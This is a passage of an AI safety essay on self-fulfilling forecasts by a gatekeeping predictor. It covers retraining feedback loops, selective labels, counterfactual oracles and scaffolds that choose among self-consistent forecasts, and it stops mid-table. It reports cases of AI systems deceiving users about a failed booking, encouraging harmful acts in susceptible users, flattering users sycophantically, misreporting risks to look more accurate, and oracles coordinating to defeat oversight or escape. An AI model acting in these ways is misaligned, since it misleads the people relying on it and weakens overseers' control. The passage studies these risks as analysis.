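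Explicit agency is therefore better than hidden agency, mainly because people can check and change the goal, but it does not make the resulting behaviour easy to foresee.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, argues that most theories of rational agency assume a "dualistic" agent, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. The main example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. Real agents are embedded in their environment. They are smaller than it, are made of parts similar to its other parts, and can reason about themselves. The environment may also contain copies of them.

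The same is true of a predictor, whether or not it is an agent. The pump firm's predictor runs on a computer in the world, and its estimates affect which pumps the firm builds and how engineers treat them. To forecast the firm's failures over the next five years, it needs some model of its own influence. The detail required depends on the question. A forecast of rain in Montreal can almost entirely ignore the predictor's influence, but a gatekeeper's forecasts of what the firm will build depend heavily on its own verdicts.

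Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is part of the world and that this complicates their mathematics. They avoid part of the problem by including the released number in the question, so the predictor doesn't need to work out what it would have answered. But their definition of the harm caused by an answer changes only that answer and keeps the rule for all the others fixed. Over five years, the predictor might answer thousands more questions about the same factory. To judge the long-term effects of today's answer, it has to forecast its later answers too.

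A Bayesian predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the truth is among the hypotheses it started with, a condition called the grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the predictor is part of the world it predicts, because the true hypothesis then has to describe the predictor as well. Meulemans and colleagues explain the difficulty using two agents that try to predict each other. If the first agent's behaviour is missing from the second agent's list of hypotheses, adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its behaviour, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it there changes the first agent, and so on.

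They show that suitable lists exist. One solution uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which can reason consistently about worlds that contain its users. With either device, idealised agents can predict themselves and one another correctly in the long run. These existence proofs concern systems far beyond any real computer, so they show that accurate self-prediction is not contradictory, but not that a trained network will achieve it.

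Because these agents treat their own actions as evidence, they can also learn about others that resemble them. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows its opponent is a copy can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. If the pump firm and its insurer ran the program above with copies of the same self-predicting model, their programs could coordinate without exchanging a message. This coordination could be helpful or harmful, and an audit of either program alone would not reveal it.

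### A question with no correct answer

A predictor cannot correctly answer some questions about itself. Suppose someone asks, "Will you answer below 50% to this question?" The scaffold releases a single number. If that number is below 50%, the correct answer is yes, and if it is 50% or higher, the correct answer is no.

| Released answer | Is it below 50%? | Correct probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
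| 0% | Yes | 100% | 100 points |
| 49% | Yes | 100% | 51 points |
| 50% | No | 0% | 50 points |
| 51% | No | 0% | 51 points |
| 100% | No | 0% | 100 points |

Every answer is wrong by at least 50 points, and more data or computing power would not help. No forecast is self-consistent in the sense used earlier. The firm's relief-valve rule, which jumps at a cutoff, causes the same problem in a more practical setting.

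Bengio and colleagues build their formal language in layers, and a statement can mention the predictor's released answer to a question only if that question is from a lower layer. A question therefore can't refer to itself by name, but it can still do so by description. For example, "Will the number that the scaffold releases at noon be below 50%?" is an ordinary question about the world, but it has the same problem if the scaffold answers it at noon.

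The predictor itself can handle this question without contradiction. If asked what would happen if the scaffold released 30%, it should answer that the number would certainly be below 50%. If asked about 70%, it should answer that the number certainly would not be. The difficulty arises only when the scaffold has to choose a number to release. If no number is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the one that comes closest. Here that would be 50%, which is still wrong by 50 points. The scaffold can also release nothing, which seems better in this case. The predictor can then correctly forecast that the scaffold will give no answer below 50%.

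Reflective oracles avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random, but randomness solves only half of the problem. Suppose the scaffold tosses a coin and releases either 49% or 51%. Before the toss, the predictor can correctly assign a 50% chance to the released number being below 50%. But whichever number the scaffold releases will be wrong by 51 points.

### Whether ignorance of itself would help

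A predictor might seem safer if it had no self-knowledge. In the post on the Predict-O-Matic described earlier, John_Maxwell argued that this may happen by default, because learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. Such a predictor's model of the world might include a machine that makes forecasts without identifying that machine as the predictor itself. Modelling the machine in full detail would require simulating a predictor that was simulating a predictor, and so on without end. Maxwell expected a practical system to avoid this by using a rough model of the machine.

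A commenter objected that training favours simple networks. A network that had learned about itself would contain its method of prediction twice, once in the part that makes forecasts and once in its model of the world. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and the network would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell replied that a network gets no special access to its own code, just as people don't learn how brains work by having one. The commenter answered that people still have good models of themselves. The disagreement depends partly on the training data, since a network would gain little from modelling itself if the data never mentioned it. The Scientist AI would gain more, because its training is supposed to cover the effects of its own released answers.

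Another participant thought that a predictor unaware of having any outputs would be comparatively safe, since it couldn't choose them for their effects. But a worry raised in the same discussion was that a system good at finding patterns would eventually notice that it resembles the machine it knows about. Nobody there offered a tested way to prevent this.

Even lasting ignorance would not remove every problem. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell considers a predictor that models the machine only roughly, as something whose forecasts always seem to come true. Suppose the predictor considers a future in which the machine forecasts X, and calculates that publishing X would lead to Y instead. This contradicts its belief that the machine is always right, so it changes the machine's forecast to Y. If publishing Y would lead to Z, it changes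 the forecast again. The process stops only at a forecast that would come true once published. In the firm's maintenance example, the predictor would go through 0%, 20%, 28% and so on toward one third, within a single calculation and without new data.

A predictor that knows nothing of its own existence could do the same with another forecaster it believed to be reliable. Maxwell's example is a system that builds a story about the future and keeps changing it to make it more plausible. The system drops stories in which the trusted forecaster turns out to be wrong, because they look implausible. When a commenter asked for details, Maxwell conceded that the process might get stuck before it reached a self-consistent story. The risk therefore depends on the forecasting method as well as the predictor's beliefs.

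A commenter on the original post described a stranger possibility. Suppose a predictor comes to believe that the metal box on your desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the predictor. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. If the answer is low, you will do less to protect them, keep more records on paper and buy more paperclips. The predictor works out that the box will give the lowest probability that would be accurate once you acted on it. Since that answer will be correct, the predictor gives it. The predictor has no goal concerning paperclips and has made no error, but it gives the same answer as a paperclip maximiser would.

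A fixed archive would give the predictor little reason to adopt such a belief. The scenario still shows that a system's rough belief about itself can become true because the system holds it. Questions that supply the released number avoid this, since the predictor then doesn't have to guess the box's output. The scaffold chooses the number instead.

Maxwell suggests asking for predictions on the assumption that everyone ignores them, and perhaps ignores any other very accurate predictor too. A commenter suggested going further and asking how a person might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. The forecast has no effect in these imagined worlds, so such questions remove the loop between forecast and outcome.

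A forecast that assumes no one will act on it can be inaccurate about the real world. Suppose each of 1,000 pumps has a 20% chance of failing if everyone ignores the forecast, but the forecast leads engineers to fit a relief valve that lowers the chance to 5%. An insurer who relies on the 20% will expect 200 failures, but there will be about 50. Critics of the Scientist AI raised this objection to an earlier version of the proposal, in which the predictor made forecasts as if it did not exist. They added that a world without the predictor would differ in other ways, since its chips and electricity would be used for something else and the people who work on it would have other jobs. Those differences may hardly matter for a pump. They would matter more for economic forecasts, and more still if a large part of the economy came to rely on the predictor.

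The 20% is the right number for an engineer deciding whether to fit the valve, provided there is another number to compare it with. Maxwell therefore suggests also asking what would happen if people took a particular action. An engineer who asks this about every available action and then takes the best one is doing by hand what the firm's program does.

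## Whether retraining lets past outputs shape the next predictor

When the pump firm eventually replaces its predictor, the firm's archive will contain years of records from factories where engineers read the old predictor's estimates and managers built only the designs it put below 15%. The guarantees from Bengio and colleagues cover one training run on a fixed dataset. They point out that a predictor gains nothing in its own run from influencing the data for the next one. This seems right, but the old predictor's answers can still affect its successor, even if no training run ever rewarded that influence.

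The formal version of their rule doesn't prevent this. Its symmetry rearranges only possible futures, and by the second training run, the first predictor's effects are in the past. A successor that matched the new posterior exactly would count as honest, even though its predecessor had helped shape the data behind that posterior.

Past outputs can influence a new predictor by changing what happens to the pumps recorded in the archive, by keeping some outcomes out of the archive, or by affecting which of several versions of the predictor the developers keep. In each case, training would push the predictor toward agency if it rewarded the resulting errors rather than only failing to correct them.

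### Records that carry the effects of old forecasts

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so from 2020 to 2025 these patients go without it and die. A model retrained on the new records estimates their chance of survival at 0%.

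This procedure only fits the model to the latest records, as in the repeated refitting described earlier, and doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. Such mistakes last because a prediction that makes itself true produces no error signal, as King and Mertens (2023) explain in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. If the model had wrongly given the patients a 60% chance of surviving and they had died anyway, the mistake would have shown up in the records. After many rounds of retraining, the remaining errors will tend to be those that confirm themselves or that nobody can check.

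A forecast can also change the records without changing the events. King and Mertens discuss software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols to those places and record more crime there, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. Similarly, if the pump firm inspects suspect designs more often, it will find more cracks in them.

Forecasts that prevent harm distort the records in the opposite direction. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining on such cases would lower the forecasts for the patients whom the warnings helped. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a real example that involved human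 decisions rather than forecasts. A model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for people with asthma because they had been getting more aggressive care. Treating them less aggressively on that basis would have been harmful.

The usual accuracy checks may not reveal the damage. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helps most.

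Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without treatment. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. Before the new policy, everyone got radiotherapy and half of all patients survived. Afterwards, only 40% do. Yet the model looks better on a standard measure, the AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

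Calibration does change in this example, since patients with a forecast of 40% now survive only 20% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no treatment that made a difference. A loss of calibration therefore shows that a model had an effect, but the effect may have been good or bad. Retraining removes even this sign, because the cancer centre's next model would forecast 20% and 60%, which is perfectly calibrated. The centre would go on withholding radiotherapy from the same patients.

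The paper uses proofs and simulations, not patient records. In the simulations, harmful deployments could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 and did not require extreme treatment effects. The results show that good accuracy after deployment is weak evidence that a model is harmless, but they don't show how often hospitals make the mistake.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the cancer example, the centre learns what happened to the patients it turned away, but when the pump firm rejects a design, there is no pump and so no outcome. Suppose ten of the firm's twenty designs have a 1% risk of failure and the other ten have a 10% risk. All of these risks are below the 15% threshold, so the firm builds all twenty if the predictor reports them accurately. A second predictor reports 1% for the safer ten but 20% for the others, so the firm builds only the safer ten.

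| Forecast for the riskier ten | Designs built | Average Brier penalty on built designs | Average penalty if every outcome were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 20% (misreport) | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.055 |

An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0099 for each safer design and 0.09 for each riskier one, which average to about 0.050. The misreport would raise the penalty on a riskier design to 0.10 if the firm built it. The firm doesn't build the riskier designs, so they drop out of the average, and the less accurate predictor appears about five times better.

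Whether training rewards the misreport depends on how the firm uses this score. If the firm tries several versions of the predictor in its factories and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty, it rewards the misreport. The difference is also easy to detect, reaching two standard errors with about 110 pumps built under each version, compared with about 1,500 in the earlier maintenance example. Making small changes to a predictor in use and keeping those that improve the average has the same effect once a change pushes a forecast past the threshold. Adding up penalties instead of averaging them is worse still, because a predictor that blocks every design has a total of zero, compared with 0.099 for the misreporting predictor and about 1.0 for the honest one.

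Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes doesn't reward the misreport. Training on each pump the firm builds moves the forecast for that type toward the observed failure rate, but a rejected design produces no outcome to train on. An honest forecast of 10% therefore tends to stay near 10%, while a mistaken forecast of 20% can persist indefinitely if it leads the firm to reject the design.

Bad luck can produce that mistake. Suppose the firm has built 20 pumps of the riskier type and uses their failure rate as its forecast. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 32% chance that at least three of them fail, which puts the forecast at 15% or more. The firm then stops building the type, so it gets no new data to correct the forecast. An estimate that is too low does get corrected, because the firm keeps building and sees more failures. A first batch of 100 pumps would reduce the chance of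 getting stuck to about 7%, but over many types and many rounds, overestimates of risk would still build up in the archive. For pumps, these mistakes are on the side of caution, but when the gate controls access to a treatment, as in the ECMO example, the same kind of mistake can kill patients.

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes become visible. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate lending algorithms are for all applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the result of retraining on all cases, even if forecasts don't influence outcomes. The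 earlier guarantees that retraining converges to a stable forecast assume that every outcome is visible, so they don't apply to a predictor retrained only on the cases it accepts.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would handle the gap better than a simple refit. Bengio and colleagues include variables in their formal model for which facts end up in the dataset, so the posterior can account for why some outcomes are missing. If the firm rejected a design only because of a recorded forecast, the missing pump is no further evidence that the design was bad. The posterior would then stay where the earlier evidence left it, without improving. Their argument for accuracy assumes that the data become more and more informative about how the world works, which is less likely to hold for designs the gatekeeper blocks.

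### Keeping the version that did best in use

Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that selecting among versions of a system can change what it learns even when its score stays the same. They tested very small systems that could score well either as intended or by changing future data. A system failed a test if it used the second method.

In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers at each step, both zero on average, and its penalty was the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimized the expected penalty at the current step. However, predicting above 0.5 for one of them removed the random variation in the other at the next step. This added about 0.25 to the current expected penalty and reduced the next one, so a learner that minimizes only the current penalty should never do it.

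The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set up the learning rule to count only the immediate reward, so they wanted the agent to defect every time. An agent that always defected scored −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperated scored 0.

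With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the large ones often failed, especially when replacements were frequent. Each learner still adjusted itself only for the current step, but selection favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier behaviour.

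Selection had this effect even when it happened after every step and used only the latest score. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a cooperating agent has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. Selection can therefore favour influencing the future even when long-term benefits are not explicitly calculated.

One learner, which used Q-learning, failed without any selection. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If an agent mostly repeats its last action, its reward is usually 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects. Cooperation can then have the higher average, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. When the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, it ended up cooperating most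 of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. Without that memory, it always learned to defect. The result is narrow, but it shows that a learner can pick up the unintended behaviour just by treating a correlation in its own data as an effect.

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small network predicted which article each user would click, and its prediction determined the top article. Seeing an article on a topic increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Over 20 trials with 20 networks each, selecting for accuracy made the predictions improve faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. This extra drift appeared only among networks that were more than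 60% accurate. Below that, selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training.

Adding selection was enough to produce the unwanted behaviour, even though the tasks and scores stayed the same. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into all of these environments, so the experiments don't show how common that possibility is elsewhere.

The effect of selection depends partly on how often it happens. Suppose one trained predictor in a million is dangerous in the sense of Bengio and colleagues. If the firm trains five and keeps one, the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is at most five in a million, however it chooses. Now suppose it trains five variants of the one it kept, keeps the best, and does this for ten rounds. It has then chosen one of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible lines of development. If one line in a million leads to a dangerous predictor,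 the same reasoning gives an upper limit above 1, which rules nothing out. The actual chance would come near the limit only if dangerous predictors also scored unusually well. But a safety bound for each training run can become useless if developers keep choosing between runs. The misreport of 20% doesn't require a rare predictor, because slightly pessimistic ones are common.

### Language models trained on the reactions of users

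Later experiments found similar effects in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they collected the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the model on the conversations rated especially good or bad, and used the retrained model in the next round.

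Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get bad ratings, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, simulated therapy clients wanted approval for things like drug use or violence. When only 2% of the clients rewarded such approval, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

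This is much stronger than the drift in the intensive care example, because the training directly rewarded the model for how users reacted. The experiment also started with a conversational assistant, not a predictor, and the users were simulated. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though all of them are now old. The experiment is most relevant to predictors as a warning about training on convenient feedback. If the pump firm trained its predictor on ratings from the engineers who read its estimates, it would reward estimates that engineers like.

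OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check.

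The company had also tested the update against the existing model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Tests on fixed sets of questions looked good too, although none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and began withdrawing it three days later. Users' reactions therefore affected both the model's training and the decision to release it. We can't separate the two effects using this account, but it shows that a developer with expert testers and a formal review process can select a model for its effect on users without meaning to.

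### Tagging, auditing and building rejected designs

The simplest way to deal with affected records is for the firm to note beside each outcome which estimate the engineers saw and what they did in response. In the ECMO example, such notes would show that the patients who died from 2020 to 2025 had not received the treatment. If a model estimated survival with and without ECMO separately, those deaths would then be no reason to lower its estimate for treated patients to 0%. Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. With ordinary records, it relies on the strong assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

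Tagging would stop the estimate from falling, but the estimate would remain at 9%. Because no such patient receives ECMO, the tagged archive would still lack the outcomes needed to show that the machines have improved and to correct the old forecast.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, which leaves the model with less to learn from. The article adds that large datasets may include patients whose doctors had no AI forecast, or who received treatment despite a poor one. These cases are especially informative, but they become rarer as more doctors use and follow the forecasts.

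Consequence-invariance allows developers to choose among versions only by tests on fixed data. An audit would have to cover informal decisions, such as a manager's preference for the version that caused fewer complaints, as well as automatic ones. Fixed tests can miss a problem that nobody thought to test for, as they did at OpenAI. A developer that notices serious harm in use should withdraw the model, but that is also a choice based on consequences. A reasonable compromise is to set the grounds for withdrawal in advance, record every withdrawal decision, and not choose the replacement by its performance in use.

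Krueger and colleagues tested another remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment so that when one learner changes its surroundings, the next one gets the benefit. This cut failures in both small tests to almost the level of ordinary training, except in some cases with few learners and constant selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't noticeably reduce the drift on the simulated news site. It also wouldn't help with the pump firm's missing outcomes, because a predictor that blocks the riskier designs improves its average on the same batch, before anyone could move it to another factory.

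The direct remedy for missing outcomes is to build some of the rejected designs anyway. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses AI systems in which a fast predictor decides what a slower component carries out, recommends sampling suppressed options at a known rate. Adding randomness only among the options that the gate accepts would still leave the rejected ones with no chance of selection. The rate must also be independent of the predictor's scores. If the firm checked only near misses with forecasts between 15% and 25%, a predictor that reported 30% would not be checked.

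Suppose the firm builds a random 10% of the designs it would otherwise reject. Under the misreport of 20%, it builds one of the ten riskier designs on average. Adding that design's result to the others with equal weight gives an average penalty of about 0.018, still much lower than the honest predictor's 0.050. The firm has to count each sampled design ten times, so that it also represents the nine the firm didn't build. The misreporting predictor's expected penalty then becomes 0.055, which is higher than the honest predictor's.

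To learn this, the firm needs about 64 sampled pumps, the number at which a true failure rate of 10% differs from the forecast of 20% by two standard errors. If it samples 10% of rejected pumps, it must wait for about 640 rejections. About six of the 64 pumps will fail if the true rate is 10%, and about 13 if the forecast was right. The firm could install the sampled pumps on a test stand, where a failure endangers nobody, but pumps may fail differently there than in a factory.

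When sampling is too dangerous, there are several substitutes, all of them weaker:

- Another model can fill in the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this to check whether decisions treat different groups fairly. If that model has learned only from accepted cases, it may share the gatekeeper's mistakes.
- In lending, analysts have long tried to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of accepted ones. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a test of the assumption behind this found that it holds only under narrow conditions.
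- Experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from observing whether a patient would have recovered. It treats them as imperfect, and evaluates those cases separately from the ones with a known outcome.
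- Other decision-makers may accept what one rejects. A competitor with a threshold of 25% might build the riskier pumps, and the firm could learn from its results. This stops working if every company uses the same predictor and the same threshold.

None of these fully replaces an observed outcome. For the harms that matter most to Bengio and colleagues, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, no sampling rate would be acceptable. A gatekeeper against such harms will have to rely on simulations, partial tests and similar cases to evaluate the actions it blocks, and retraining will do little to correct it if it is too cautious.

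## Who chooses when several forecasts would each come true

Retraining on the results of past forecasts often leads a predictor to a forecast that comes true once people have seen it, and sometimes there are several such forecasts. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the newspaper could print a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, and the run would then be that likely. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these forecasts, but whoever chooses between them also decides how likely the run is.

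Choosing by expected score would not help. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for 10%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for 90%. A predictor that chose the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score would never output 60%, but 10% and 90% would tie, so the score would not decide between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always the lowest or the highest one.

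Repeated refitting settles on a forecast without comparing scores in this way. If the newspaper first prints a 59% chance of a bank run, then keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that resulted from printing it, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 61%, the forecast rises to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such procedures could be safer because the result depends on the starting point rather than on a goal. The drawback is that an arbitrary starting value could decide whether the bank fails.

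Researchers have proposed several designs that take this choice away from the predictor. The designs differ in what makes the choice instead, and some suit a gatekeeper much better than others.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people do read it, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward for an answer o about a quantity F is

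reward = I × S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers count, so the best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

This removes the choice among self-consistent forecasts. If the chance of a run is 20% when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle answers 20%, regardless of what would happen if the newspaper printed 10%, 60% or 90%. But people do read most of the answers. Printing 20% lowers the chance of a run to about 16%, so the printed forecast is about four points too high.

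The error can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made profits from 0 to 25. If investors and consumers read it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody read. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not. If a company would make 6 with the forecast hidden, the network forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 when people read that forecast. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true after people read it.

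Hiding answers is also inefficient. If the draw hides 1% of them, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and the people who asked those 1,000 questions get no reply. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the design amounts to ordinary learning from new cases, with the cases chosen at random. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

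With a gatekeeper, the pump firm also has to build any design whose estimate the draw hides, because rejecting the design would leave no outcome to score. Like building a random sample of rejected designs, this may be acceptable for pumps but not for an AI system's potentially catastrophic actions.

### When several oracles are in use

The design assumes that nobody sees a forecast when the oracle's answer is hidden, which is no longer true if someone else has an oracle too. Suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle, and each independently hides a random 1% of its answers. When the first newspaper hides its forecast, the second still prints one 99% of the time. Each oracle therefore learns how depositors react to the other's forecasts.

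If depositors react to a single printed forecast as they did in the original example, the two oracles can settle at about 10%, 62% or 88%. This is almost the same problem as before, even though neither oracle ever learns from a case that its own answer affected. The newspapers could avoid it by sharing one random draw, so that they hide either both answers or neither. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn of a related problem when a single user has two oracles. If the first oracle's answer is hidden, the user must not ask the second the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which people have read the second's answer.

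Oracles might also coordinate deliberately. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this would defeat the design. An oracle might reason like a player who cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In the newspaper example, both oracles could announce that a run is certain. Whenever one newspaper hid its answer, the other's announcement would usually make a run 94.6% likely, so the hidden answer would be nearly right. Each oracle's expected penalty would be about 0.061, compared with 0.091 if both put the chance of a run at about 10%.

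Either oracle could do slightly better by answering 94% while the other kept to 100%. An oracle that considered only the direct effects of its own answer would therefore not keep to the arrangement, but one that saw the two answers as linked might. Ordinary training on hidden answers doesn't reward treating the answers as linked. But Armstrong and O'Rorke intend their design to be safe even if the oracle is an extremely intelligent agent that would escape if it gained from doing so, and such an agent might reason this way.

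The post raises the same objection to Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. If two oracles can each send five bits, together they can send any of 1,024 messages, and some combination of safe answers might be harmful. Armstrong and O'Rorke recognise this risk and recommend using several such oracles only if people can check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

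### Asking what each possible answer would lead to

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold released each of many possible numbers. For the bank, a perfect predictor would give these estimates:

| Number released | Chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The predictor favours no row of this table. The scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

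q = estimated chance of a run if the scaffold releases q,

which Bengio and colleagues call the performative prediction consistency constraint. If several numbers satisfy it, the scaffold picks one by explicit, audited criteria. The choice then belongs to whoever writes the criteria.

Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer the safer option, which here means printing 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the scaffold would print 60%, and the bank would face a 60% chance of a run when it could have had 10%. Preferring the safer option gives a much better result, but it selects an output for its effect, which makes the scaffold slightly agentic. That seems acceptable for a bank run, which almost nobody wants. It is harder to justify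 for a forecast of grain prices that would come true at either a high or a low price, because farmers would prefer the high price and bakers the low one.

Small errors in the predictor's estimates can also change which self-consistent forecasts the scaffold finds. When the released forecast is between 60% and 90%, the chance of a run is at most about 2.2 points higher than the forecast. If the estimates were all 2.5 points too low, the scaffold would find only one self-consistent forecast, at about 6%. If they were all 5.5 points too high, it would find only the one at 100%. In either case, the error would determine which forecast is released, and the rule for choosing among several would not be used.

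Getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem, partly because the newspaper prints only one number. If the scaffold asks about every whole percentage from 0 to 100, it gets 101 answers, but only the answer for the printed number can be checked against what happens to the bank.

Records from other banks are little help in predicting what would happen if a newspaper printed 90% for a sound bank. Forecasters mostly print 90% for banks that are already in trouble, and many of those would have failed anyway. Printing numbers at random would separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the bank's condition, but it would cause some bank runs.

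Bengio and colleagues suggest generating training questions from fragments of causal models. This could teach the predictor to work out what a causal model implies, but not whether that model describes depositors accurately.

This design suits a gatekeeper better than a counterfactual oracle does, because it doesn't require anyone to let unvetted actions through. But the firm has to ask how likely a pump is to fail if it gets built, rather than how likely it is to fail at all. Suppose a pump has a 25% chance of failing if the firm builds it, and the predictor estimates the chance that it will fail at all. If the scaffold releases a number below 15%, the firm builds the pump and the chance is 25%. Otherwise the firm rejects the design and the chance is zero. As with the relief valve, no number is self-consistent.

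### Forecasts for each possible decision

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if someone makes a particular decision. It removes the part of the forecast's influence that works through the decision. The pump firm can ask about building and about rejecting, and neither answer depends on which it will do.

The bank run has no such solution, because thousands of depositors each make their own decision. Even for the firm, "build the pump" doesn't specify details such as how often engineers will inspect it, and the forecast may still influence those details. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a paper by Rubi Hudson, gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to go to. The forecasts can still affect which dish the diner orders.

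Conditional forecasts also give the predictor a new kind of influence over which decision people make. Suppose the firm wants a pump that lasts ten years and will build one of two designs. Design A has a 50% chance of lasting that long, and design B has a 25% chance. The firm builds whichever design has the higher forecast and later scores the predictor on that pump.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Design built | Expected Brier penalty |
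|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | A | 0.250 |
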